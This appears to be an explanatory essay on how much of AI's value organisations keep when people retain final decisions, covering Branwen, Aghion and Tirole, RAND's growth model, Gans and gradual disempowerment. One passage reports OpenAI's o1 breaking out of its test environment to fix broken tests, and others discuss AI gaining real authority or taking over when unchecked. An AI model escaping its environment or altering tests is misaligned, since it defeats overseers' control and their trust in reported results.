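# How much of AI's competitive value can be captured when people keep the final decision

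## Advising, deciding and how to compare them

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to read medical scans, score loan applications, trade securities and sort intelligence reports. For each of these jobs, they must choose whether a person or the AI makes the final decision. A hospital can have a program suggest a diagnosis for a doctor to accept or reject, or it can let the program's diagnosis stand. The choice affects performance as well as safety, because checking each recommendation takes time and the person checking may improve it or make it worse. Some argue that organisations that keep people as deciders give up much of AI's value and will lose to rivals that don't. Others argue that most of the value lies in the analysis, which a person can use without giving up the decision.

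A navigation app shows a driver the fastest route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it, while a self-driving car takes the route itself. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, also uses this example. The app illustrates **advisory use**, in which AI analyses and recommends, but a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. The car has **delegated authority**, which means its decisions take effect without a person approving each one. People still control a good deal under delegation. The passenger picks the destination, and regulators decide which roads the car may use.

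*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, treats recommending an action and executing it as different responsibilities, even though the calculation behind them may be identical. Permission to act can change how fast and how far the consequences spread and whether anyone can undo them, and it can remove a chance to review the action first. A more capable system also need not have more authority. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a very capable AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by, for example, browsing the web or running code) has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

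### Between advice and delegation

*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, points out that having people make each decision does not scale with the number of decisions. Several arrangements therefore send only some cases to a person.

In **selective automation**, AI decides the cases in which it is confident and people decide the rest. Usually, the program assigns a probability to each possible answer and passes the case on if the highest probability falls below a threshold, such as 0.9. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) tested this on a small program that had learned to copy a "teacher" in a video game. On 30,385 game situations held back from training, the small program would have handled 90.8% alone at the 0.9 threshold. It agreed with the teacher on 98.4% of those, compared with 96.1% of all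 situations. Agreement on the cases it would have handed over was therefore only about 73%, so the threshold picked out the hard ones. However, the test compared choices on stored situations, with no live play, and a copy can agree with its teacher and still be wrong.

Confidence is an imperfect guide. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the most accurate policy chose between the AI's answer and the participant's based on the gap between the AI's two highest probabilities. This result is a benchmark rather than a test of the policy, because it reused answers participants had already given. The paper also warns that a model can be confidently wrong, and no confidence threshold will catch those errors. It notes that the same signal can be used when the AI only advises, with the person making every decision and checking low-confidence cases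 more closely.

Under **approval by exception**, AI acts within limits set by rule and asks a person only when a case falls outside them. Feng and colleagues call this person an "approver". It is the fourth of their five roles, which run from the operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help, to the observer, who can only watch and press an off-switch. In their running example, a user requests a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. With an approver, the agent plans the research, chooses the datasets and runs the analysis without asking. It stops when it needs a password or an access key, and again to confirm the format of the report. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes a looser version, in which people watch the system and step in only when they get a report of an anomaly.

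An AI can also be given partial authority. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, gives the AI's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1 and the remainder to an established method that the organisation has validated separately. If the AI recommends putting 10% of a fund into a company and the established method recommends 4%, a weight of one half means investing 7%. This suits decisions about quantities better than yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient, which have no middle option.

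### Formal and real authority

These definitions describe who holds the right to decide, but someone can hold that right and have little control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide **formal authority** and effective control over decisions **real authority**. Their examples come from companies and governments. In companies, shareholders have limited control over their directors, who may defer to the top executives, who in turn often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

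Information explains the gap. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate face a set of projects whose payoffs neither of them knows at first. With some effort the boss learns the payoffs with probability E, and the subordinate learns them with probability e. An informed boss picks her favourite project, worth B to her. An uninformed boss does best to accept whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since a blind choice could turn out very badly. His favourite project is worth α × B to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his interests match hers. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

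E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

and the subordinate has real authority in a fraction (1 − E) × e of cases. Now put AI in the subordinate's place. Suppose it always has a proposal (e = 1) and a manager finds time to look properly into one case in five (E = 0.2). The manager signs everything, and AI effectively decides 80% of it. Nobody here is lazy or deceived: given what the manager knows, signing is the best she can do. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both push this way. A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each, and a boss with a short deadline makes a cursory check, or none if she trusts the subordinate enough.

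They also describe "contingent delegation", a forerunner of approval by exception. The subordinate starts a project without asking. Stopping it later is costly, so the boss does this only when letting it run would cause a large loss.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to the AI models that companies buy from vendors. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park adds that the vendor's training limits what the system will recommend, a complication that Aghion and Tirole's boss does not face. When Park compared one model before and after such training, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when circumstances justified a change.

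*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a demanding standard for real approval. The person must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually **override** the AI, which means departing from its recommendation.

### Acting to learn and acting to decide

Arguments about delegation often fail to distinguish between two things an AI system might do by itself. It might gather information, by asking a question or running a search, or it might make decisions that take effect without a person's approval.

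Google's experimental medical system g-AMIE is advisory, even though it interviews patients on its own, because a doctor makes the decisions. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested it in text interviews with actors playing patients. It chose its own questions, formed a list of possible diagnoses and then asked more questions to tell them apart. A separate component checked each message and removed anything that amounted to medical advice for that patient. The system then wrote up the case with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A doctor later reviewed and edited the file, and either authorised the message or arranged a follow-up consultation.

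Branwen's essay treats both kinds of action as one thing, agency. It contrasts "tool" AIs, which only compute and inform, with "agent" AIs, which act. Branwen expects agents to win for two reasons. They are better at acting, and they also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn more than one that cannot. The Go program AlphaGo, for instance, first learned to predict human moves, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. The point about learning is a good one, but most of the essay's examples of it concern data and computation. An organisation can let an AI make those choices and still require a person to approve the final decision. The learning argument therefore counts against tools that cannot search or ask questions, but much less against using AI as an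 adviser.

Gathering information is harder to separate from making a decision when the inquiry itself has consequences. A biopsy yields information but also injures the patient, and a trader's test order can move the price. In such cases, a person who must approve decisions has to approve the inquiry too, so advisory use loses some of the learning as well as the speed.

### The captured share

The **captured share** is the gain from advisory use divided by the gain from delegated authority, with both gains measured against people working without AI. A rough piece of accounting helps to show what moves it. It is a device for this comparison only and comes from no published study:

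Gain = number of decisions handled × average improvement per decision × fraction of value left after delay

The captured share is then the product of three ratios, each the advisory figure divided by the delegated figure. Two hypothetical cases show how much the share can vary.

An insurer's claims office receives 10,000 claims a day. Its staff can review the AI's recommendations on 2,000 of them, and the other 8,000 turn out as they would have without AI. On the claims they review, the staff keep 80% of the improvement the AI would have made by itself, and lose 5% of the value to delay. In the other case, a company's board makes twelve large decisions a year using AI analysis. The directors also keep 80% of the improvement, and lose 2% to delay.

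| | Claims office | Board |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions handled | 2,000 / 10,000 = 0.20 | 12 / 12 = 1.00 |
| Improvement kept | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Value left after delay | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Captured share | about 15% | about 78% |

The claims staff judge as well as the directors do, and nearly all of the difference comes from volume. Training the staff until they lost none of the improvement would raise the office's share only to 19%, while doubling the number of reviewers would raise it to 30%. For the board, better judgement is almost the only improvement worth making, and perfect use of the AI's advice would raise its share to 98%.

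The 15% figure assumes that every claim offers the same room for improvement. If the staff could pick out 2,000 claims that held half of the total possible improvement, the share would be 38%. The office could also switch to selective automation, with AI settling 8,000 claims and the staff settling the other 2,000. If every claim offered the same room for improvement, this would yield about 95% of the gain from full delegation.

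The staff could reach 95% with less effort by signing all 10,000 recommendations unread. The ratios for volume and improvement would then be one, leaving delay as the only loss. AI would still formally be advising, but it would hold all of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. A high captured share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the reviewers can examine carefully. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the same issue under the management term "span of control", which here means how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

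The share can exceed one when a person and an AI together do better than either alone, which is called **complementarity**. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines the AI's information with their own but overlooks how much the two overlap, and so counts some evidence twice. When the overlap is moderate, the person with AI advice does better than the AI alone until the AI's lead over the unaided person passes a certain threshold. Beyond that threshold, the AI alone does better. When the overlap is severe, the AI alone does better as soon as it is more capable than the unaided person.

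The captured share can also fall below zero. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to an organisation that must give the final say either to an employee or to an AI system. The better the AI, the less effort the employee puts into gathering information, because they can fall back on its recommendation. In an illustrative example using the simplest version of the model, the AI identifies the organisation's best project half the time. The employee's favourite project is worth 60% as much to the organisation as its best one, and the organisation's best project is worth 60% as much to the employee as their favourite. The organisation earns 0.60 of the highest possible profit without AI, 0.65 with the AI in charge, and 0.57 with the employee in charge and the AI advising, so the captured share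 is −0.6.

The ratio means little when AI working alone is no better than people, because its denominator is then zero or negative. When the denominator is only slightly above zero, the ratio is unstable, and reporting the two gains separately is more informative.

The accounting also leaves out rare disasters. Suppose that delegated decisions normally gain a dollar each, but one in a million loses two million dollars. The average is then a loss of about a dollar per decision, yet a trial of 10,000 decisions would have a 99% chance of including no disaster and showing a gain of a dollar per decision. Branwen's essay gives the example of Knight Capital, a high-frequency trading firm. Such firms can't have many people in the loop, so when the software goes wrong, losses can mount before anyone finds the fault.

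### Total gain and competitive edge

An organisation can capture most of the gain and still lose to a rival. If two trading firms spot the same mispriced share, the faster one takes the profit and the slower one gets nothing, however narrow the margin. Branwen's essay describes a similar pattern in "advanced chess", in which each side is a person and a program playing together. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. From around 2007, by the essay's account, teams increasingly won by having their program exploit the other side's human mistakes, some as small as a mouse slip. A losing team might still have captured nearly all of its program's value, averaged over all its moves.

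Most organisations are not in a race of that kind. If a hospital captures 80% of the possible gain, its patients are worse off than they could be, but they do not all leave for a hospital across town that captures 100%. Much also depends on rivals. If the law requires every lender to have a person approve each loan, all of them give up part of the gain and their ranking may hardly change. The invented board, which captures 78%, could go for years without noticing the missing 22%, but the shortfall could matter if one of its twelve decisions is a bid for a company that a rival with slightly better judgement also wants.

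## The case that keeping people as deciders gives up much of the advantage

The case against using AI only as an adviser is that as AI becomes faster, cheaper and more accurate, the person who has to approve its decisions accounts for a growing share of the time, cost and error that remain. This argument does not require AI to be a better judge than people today. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen makes it in reply to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky observed that most software first works out which action would score best, and then either displays the answer or acts on it. Programmers who can separate the two steps can stop at the display, and Karnofsky expected the result to be extremely useful and much safer. Branwen replies that stopping there gives up a great deal, because the AI does less valuable work and also learns less.

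### People as the slow step

The economic half of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a fraction p of it can run s times faster. The rest of the job, 1 − p, takes as long as before, so the new time is (1 − p) + p/s. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, p/s can only shrink towards zero, so the factor never exceeds 1 / (1 − p). (Branwen's own illustration is slightly off. Abolishing a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by about 11%, since 1/0.9 is 1.11, and not by the 10% the essay gives.)

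Suppose a team spends nine hours analysing a proposal and one hour getting it approved. If AI cuts the analysis to nine minutes, the job takes 69 minutes instead of 600, which is about 8.7 times faster. No further improvement in the AI can make the job more than ten times faster while approval still takes an hour. If the team also drops the approval, the job takes nine minutes, which is about 67 times faster than it originally was.

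| Time for analysis | Speed-up with one hour's approval | Speed-up without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 1 | 1.1 |
| 9 minutes | 8.7 | 67 |
| 54 seconds | 9.9 | 667 |

Before AI, dropping the approval would have made the team 11% faster. Now it would make the team nearly eight times faster, because approval takes as long as before but has gone from 10% of the total time to 87%. People who hold this view expect the pressure to drop approval to grow. As the last row shows, a further tenfold improvement in the AI would make the team only 13% faster if it keeps its approver, but ten times faster if it does not.

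The share of AI's advantage that a team captures while keeping an approver depends on what it does with the time saved. If it handles one proposal a day, the advantage is the time saved. Advisory use saves 531 minutes and delegation saves 591, so the team captures 90% of the savings. If it has an endless queue, or if each proposal builds on the result of the last, the advantage is the number of extra proposals it can finish. In a 40-hour week it used to finish 4. It now finishes about 35 with approval and 267 without, so it captures 12% of the increase. Branwen's argument is about the second kind of work, and the essay's main example is high-frequency trading.

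The figures also assume that approval always takes an hour. If a good summary from the AI let the approver finish in 15 minutes, the job would run 25 times faster, and the maximum speedup would rise to 40 times. Advisory use can therefore improve too, but it is still limited by how fast people can read and judge.

Speed can justify handing decisions to an AI even if it makes them less well. If an unapproved decision were worth half as much as an approved one, 267 unapproved decisions would still be worth almost four times as much as 35 approved ones. This calculation doesn't hold if bad decisions do damage instead of merely achieving less.

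Branwen applies the same reasoning to mistakes. Once a machine makes few errors, the person supervising it may add more than they remove. Branwen cites airline accidents, most of which now come from human error, and doubts whether pilots who oversee an autopilot still make flights safer. The accident record can't show whether they do, because it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented. Branwen also expects supervisors to get worse over time, like drivers who follow GPS directions and stop learning the roads.

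The last economic argument is about what customers want. Someone who asks for a route wants to be at the destination, and an investor who asks for advice wants the profit. Branwen expects buyers to stop settling for advice when they can have the result itself. YouTube, for example, used to recommend videos with a system that predicted which one a viewer would watch next. It replaced that system with one that used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to account for the later effects of each recommendation. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Viewers still chose what to watch, but no employee approved each recommendation, and it's hard to see how one could have. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop such changes elsewhere.

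### Learning by acting

The second half of the essay argues that systems that act also learn more. Part of this argument is close to a proof. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. Branwen adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting does not help, and enough time to benefit from its exploration. Those conditions matter a good deal to an organisation, because exploration involves mistakes. A hospital, for example, can't let an AI learn by trial and error which treatments to avoid.

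The more practical argument is that a learner able to choose its data needs far less of it. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose at which a chemical becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing doses at random would take about a thousand tests. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time would take only ten, because each result halves the range. The essay cites theoretical results in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

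An AI that chooses its own actions can also fill gaps in existing records. A program that has only studied human games of Go may respond badly to certain hopeless strategies, because no one in the records tried them. A robot that studies random arm movements will see hardly any successful grips, so it has to try its best guess, see how that fails and try again. Branwen finds the same advantage at every level of an AI system, from a network that chooses which part of an image to examine to one that chooses the design of its successor. Such systems need more computation and are harder to build.

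Advisory use gives up little of this, since an AI can make such choices while a person keeps the final decision. Current systems search the web, write programs, run them and correct the errors. A drug company could let an AI choose compounds, have a robotic laboratory test them and use the results to choose the next batch, while a committee still decides which compound to try on patients. Much learning also needs no action. Branwen notes that GPT-3, an early large language model, learned to imitate agents just by predicting text.

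The line between letting an AI investigate and letting it act is less secure than this suggests. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The page argues that training AI to be more effective also makes it more driven, and that companies build agents because customers want them. An organisation that lets an AI experiment freely therefore can't rely on it to observe the limit on its decisions, and has to enforce that limit, for instance through passwords and access rights.

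One kind of learning does depend on decisions taking effect. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions to learn from their failures. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. If that is right, an organisation that delegates decisions early starts learning from failures sooner, and a more cautious rival may struggle to catch up.

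When an AI only advises, people still approve many of its recommendations and can record the outcomes, but they can't observe what would have followed from the recommendations they reject. If loan officers turn down every unusual applicant the AI would have accepted, nobody learns whether those applicants would have repaid. A lender can get some of this information by approving a small trial in advance in which the AI chooses the applicants.

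Approval also slows the cycle of trying and learning, but how much this matters depends on how long the results take. Waiting an hour for approval slows learning a lot when a software test returns its result in seconds, but makes no difference when a loan takes three years to go bad. The learning half of Branwen's argument is therefore strongest in the same fast, repetitive work as the economic half, and adds rather little elsewhere.

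### When the best advice is to delegate

Stuart Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control, such as money, energy and influence. The best plan uses those resources well, and one of them is the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the person has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan gives the AI a larger part in carrying it out, and the more capable the AI, the better such a plan becomes. The plan might give the AI this role openly, copy its software into an agent, or just arrange for people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice.

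If a hospital asks how to report scans sooner with the staff it has, the right answer may be to stop having a radiologist sign off the clear ones. An honest consultant could give that advice, and an AI wouldn't need ambitions of its own to give it too.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that a tool with a finite task would do the task and stop, just as a map program asked for directions to one town does not give directions to another. Another replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop does not limit what the plan contains. The first reader's objection still has some force, because a person who wants to keep the final decision can make that a condition of the plan, and a plan that removes it then fails the task. Armstrong claimed only that the argument holds in a simple invented case, and left open how far it extends to real systems. A third reader asked how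 anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time, which is probably the more realistic worry for most organisations.

### Losing to those who defer

Delegation can be worth more, and the competitive argument is that organisations may also have to delegate whether they like it or not. If AI comes to decide better, faster or more cheaply than people in some line of work, some organisations will let it decide and gain customers, territory or investment. The others then have to copy them or shrink. AI Impacts, a research project that catalogues arguments about AI risk, notes that better thinking, lower cost or greater speed might each be enough, so AI need not be wiser than people for the argument to work. In this version of the argument, the process ends with AI making most decisions and people losing control of the future.

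In *What we're doing here*, Cotra set out to think ahead to a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. The phrase "obsolescence regime", usually credited to Cotra, describes the point at which people who refuse to defer to AI can no longer compete. At that point, a company that insisted on a human chief executive would lose to companies run by AI, and an army with human generals would lose to one without them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Cotra described the same problem inside AI companies, which plan to use AI more and more in their own safety work. Checking everything the AI produces slows them down, but failing to check it gives the AI the power to take over.

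The military version of this argument puts the most weight on speed. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that armed forces do not necessarily want to take people out of their decisions but may feel compelled to. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked about rivals whose autonomous weapons make bad decisions but make them faster. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to races between companies as well as countries. They argue that each competitor might prefer that everyone kept people in charge, but hands over control because it fears that the others will.

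*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to whole societies. In its account, companies and governments replace people, one role after another, with machines that do the job better, and people lose influence because the institutions no longer need them. This requires neither a sudden leap in capability nor a plot by AI systems to seize power. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomes the paper as the formal treatment the idea had lacked, and sees no good solution among those proposed. A country that held back alone would fall behind, so holding back would take coordination on an unprecedented scale.

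AI Impacts also records the main counterargument, which is that people already own software that is far better than they are at many tasks and makes many "decisions" for them, and this has not generally disempowered them. To answer it, one has to argue that AI will take over the management, investment and design work that earlier software left to people. That is a forecast, and past experience with software can't settle it.

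How fast firms that keep human approvers fall behind matters as much as whether they do. Take two firms of equal size, one of which delegates and grows 6% a year while the other keeps its approvers and grows 4%. After 20 years the first has 59% of their combined sales, but the second has had two decades to change its policy, find customers who prefer a human decision or see its rival's AI make an expensive mistake. It would be defeated quickly only if the growth gap were much larger or the market were winner-take-all. The argument can still hold if no firm is defeated, because managers watch their competitors and may drop their approvers long before their own firm fails.

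### What RAND's growth model measures

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, offers the most prominent numbers on this side of the debate. The report, from the research organisation RAND, cites Branwen's essay and compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace them and multiply. Both start from the same position, and the equations for what they produce in a year differ in one term:

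Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ω × N))^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. The exponent α, set at 0.35, measures how strongly output responds to capital. N is the number of AI agents, and each agent does the work of ω people, with ω between 1 and 10. The number of agents grows with the stock of computing hardware, whose price falls 15% a year until it reaches a floor. From some date between 2026 and 2030, falling hardware prices also raise the number of agents that each unit of hardware supports.

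Technology improves through research, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 1.1 and 1.9 times as productive. Agent World adds AI researchers, each worth between 1 and 20 people. Since nobody knows the right values for most of the AI quantities, Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations of them.

On average, the economy grew 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, against 1.8% with no AI. The mean gap was 3.8 percentage points and the median was 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's GDP was about 3.6 times Tool World's on average. In about 2% of runs, where agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce, Tool World grew faster by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

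A few runs with explosive growth pull the averages up. At the median growth rates, 4.6% for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World, Agent World would be about 1.7 times as large as Tool World after 20 years. That is still a large difference, but less than half the headline figure.

The source of the gap matters more for the choice between advice and delegation. Sytsma states that the model defines Tool World as limited by human population growth. Suppose each economy has 100 workers and buys enough hardware to run agents that do the work of another 100. With capital and technology unchanged, output in Agent World rises by 57%, because 2^0.65 is 1.57. In Tool World, the hardware adds no labour. Its tools also don't directly help ordinary workers, so software that let an accountant do twice as much would raise output only through its effect on research. Given these assumptions, it is unsurprising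 that Tool World grows just 0.2 points faster than an economy without AI.

The equations also contain no term for who approves a decision. They estimate the value of replacing human labour, and the right to decide is at most a small part of that. A company could easily automate the labour and still leave the final decision to people. For example, a software company could have a thousand AI agents write its code and ten people approve every release. Its output would no longer depend on how many programmers it could hire, which is the limit that holds Tool World back. What it lost by keeping the ten people would depend on how long releases waited for approval and how often the reviewers improved or spoiled them, and the model measures neither.

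Sytsma also reports that growth took off only in runs where AI made up at least 90% of researchers, and was only slightly faster where AI made up less than 25%. This seems to count against halfway arrangements, but nobody in the model chose those percentages. They were high in runs where each agent needed little hardware, which would have raised growth anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence about an organisation that has plenty of capable AI and decides to keep people in charge of some decisions.

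The model also doesn't test the competitive argument, because it contains a single economy with no rivals, trade or war. It assumes that agents are safe and that the economy adjusts to them without friction. Sytsma therefore treats the gap as an upper bound on the benefits and asks what would justify giving them up. Safety or other advantages worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP over the 20 years would be enough. The lower figure applies to a government that is very averse to risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if the danger is a catastrophe. The bar would presumably be lower still for a government that kept people as deciders but let AI do most of the work, since it would give up less of the growth.

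## The case that most of the gain comes from analysis

The RAND model counts everything that AI workers produce as a benefit of Agent World, even though a company could use those workers and leave its decisions to people. Defenders of advisory use argue that most of AI's value comes from working out the options and their likely consequences, and that an organisation can have nearly all of that value while a person makes the choice. The view has a broad version, in which a person approves every action, and a narrow one, in which people keep only the decisions that set an organisation's direction. Most arguments for the view support only the narrow version.

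### Working out an action and carrying it out

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) proposed that software should stop before acting and give its user a summary of the best action, the intermediate results it would probably cause and the other actions that scored well. The essay criticises an AI risk research institute, which Karnofsky thought had neglected the option of building tools.

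Such a summary can be worth more than a bare answer. Suppose a retailer asks an AI to compare 200 sites for a warehouse, and the best two would earn $10 million and $9.9 million a year. The property director knows that the town next to the first site is about to ban lorries at night, which would reduce that site's earnings by $500,000 a year. The second site would then earn $400,000 a year more than the AI's top choice. Karnofsky's tool works from a fixed set of data, and people often know something that is not in it. If the AI had acted on its top score, the director could not have used what they knew.

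However, a program may calculate an action and carry it out in separate steps without leaving time for a person to decide in between. A driver has time to look at a navigation app's route before following it, but nobody could approve each small turn of a self-driving car's steering wheel, even though the software calculates each turn before making it.

Critics also told Karnofsky that a tool would need to act to collect data. Karnofsky replied that it could explain what data it needed and why, and perhaps use a short list of safe actions such as running a search. People could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once experience showed this was safe. So even the original proposal lets AI do some things without approval.

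Other critics expected developers to build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that such a developer would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and that the right response was to use security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That answer doesn't settle whether an organisation that used only tools would lose the race.

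### Strategy and the limits of prediction

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman imagine two competing companies in their GPT-3-era essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Barak and Edelman doubt that the all-AI company would have much of an advantage.

Barak and Edelman's argument depends on classifying work as short-term or long-term by whether anyone can judge it when it is delivered. Engineers can test a bridge design before the bridge is built, so designing a bridge is short-term work, however long the bridge is meant to stand. A plan to raise a company's value over ten years is long-term work, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect AI to far outdo people at many kinds of short-term work,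 but to have little or no advantage in long-term strategy.

The main reason is that events become harder to predict the further ahead one looks, until the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman give the weather as an example. An invented example shows how quickly the benefit of extra skill can shrink. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every month, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 1,000 times its original size, which takes about ten months. An AI that starts with a tenth of that error can forecast only 3.3 months further, because an error grows tenfold in that time. To gain another 3.3 months, it would have to cut its starting error tenfold again.

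The better forecaster can still win. Seeing three months further ahead could be decisive for a manufacturer that has to order scarce parts before its rivals do. But a company that can change its plans every month has less need to see ten months ahead, and AI may be better than people at changing plans quickly.

Barak and Edelman also cite the test scores of Swedish men assessed for army service. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors, but the chief executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scores. However, chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only about 0.4 above average, and scores rose with company size, which is some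 evidence against this argument. The data also cover only the human range, so they can't show what a company would gain from abilities that no candidate has.

Training is another obstacle. An AI that learns by trial and reward may have to take many steps before it finds out whether it has succeeded. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of ten-step attempts will reach the end, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts will. Developers have made a lot of progress with long tasks whose results a computer can check. But a computer can't check a company's strategy this way, and nobody can return a company to where it was last year to try a different plan.

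If this argument is right, a company loses little by keeping a human chief executive. The argument gives much weaker support to a rule that people must approve everything, because Barak and Edelman's short-term AI includes systems that drive cars and execute trades. A company with a human chief executive could still let AI make thousands of decisions a day without human approval.

In response to Branwen's essay on tools and agents, Barak accepts that agents are useful, does not argue that people must always be in the loop, and does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. Barak disagrees with Branwen about where AI's intelligence comes from, and compares a system such as GPT-3.5 to a forklift with a light adapter. The forklift is the training to predict text, which took 99.9% of the computing power and supplied the intelligence, and the adapter is the small amount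 of further training that turned the result into a chatbot. These proportions are out of date, because developers now put far more computing power into training by trial and reward. They also describe only how a model acquired its abilities, and a company can let a model make decisions however it was trained.

Readers of the original essay raised two objections that matter for organisations. One pointed out that an AI needs to far surpass people at only one kind of elaborate strategy, so the essay would have to rule out every kind. Another doubted that leaders spend their time on long-range plans, since many companies aim mostly at the next quarter's results and many politicians at the next election. To the extent that this is true, much of what leaders do is the short-term work at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel.

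### When advice works as well as authority

In *AI as Strategist*, the economist Gans (2025) asks how much an organisation gains by giving an AI control instead of letting it advise. Gans also co-wrote the model in which a better AI made employees less diligent, but this paper leaves diligence aside and concentrates on persuasion.

Suppose a manager working alone makes the right choice with probability m, and the AI's recommendation is right with probability a. When the AI is in control, the decision is right with probability a. When it only advises, the manager follows the recommendation with probability r and otherwise relies on their own judgement. The decision is then right with probability

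r × a + (1 − r) × m

Subtracting m gives the gain from advice, r × (a − m). The gain from control is a − m, so the captured share is r, the fraction of recommendations that the manager follows. By keeping the manager in charge, the organisation loses (1 − r) × (a − m), which is large only when the AI is much better than the manager and the manager often ignores its recommendations.

Gans then assumes that both a and r rise as data become more plentiful. With little data, the AI has little to offer, so withholding authority from it loses little value. With plenty of data, the AI is much better than the manager, but withholding authority still loses little because the AI can show why its recommendation is right and the manager nearly always follows it. The loss is greatest in between, when the AI has become better than the manager but can't yet show why its recommendations are right.

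One of Gans's examples compares two decisions at a manufacturer. The first three rows of the table are Gans's figures, and the last two follow from the formula above.

| | Organising the supply chain | Entering a new market |
|---|---|---|
| Manager alone is right | 80% | 60% |
| AI alone is right | 90% | 70% |
| Manager follows the AI | 85% | 40% |
| Manager with advice is right | 88.5% | 64% |
| Captured share | 85% | 40% |

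AI has the same ten-point lead in both cases. Keeping the manager in charge loses 1.5 points in the supply chain, where there are many records to cite, and 6 points in the new market, where there are few.

Gans's own calculations give advice a lower value than this. In another example, the AI is right 90% of the time, the team is right 60% of the time, and the team follows 80% of the recommendations. Gans puts the value of advice at 53% of the value of control, whereas the formula gives 80%. Gans's figure is lower because he multiplies by the ratio of the team's confidence to the AI's, 0.6 to 0.9, even for recommendations the team has adopted. But a team that copies a good decision without much confidence has still made a good decision, so 80% seems the better figure.

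The model also includes the benefit of decisions that fit together. In Gans's example of a retail chain, the manager of store formats picks the format that is best in isolation, when matching the formats to the chain's markets would be worth more. A strategist who sees this can raise revenue without knowing more about stores than that manager does. Either an order or a plan that everyone believes and follows would align the decisions. An AI could explain such a plan to every regional manager at once, which no chief executive can do.

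Gans notes that an AI adviser resembles an outside consultant, whose plan may lack credibility because staff doubt that the company will stick to it. In earlier work, the economist Eric Van den Steen found that strategies work better when they come from someone who controls the main decisions. A chief executive who adopts and announces the AI's plan can supply the authority that the AI lacks, which is a reason to keep a human decider regardless of the quality of their judgement.

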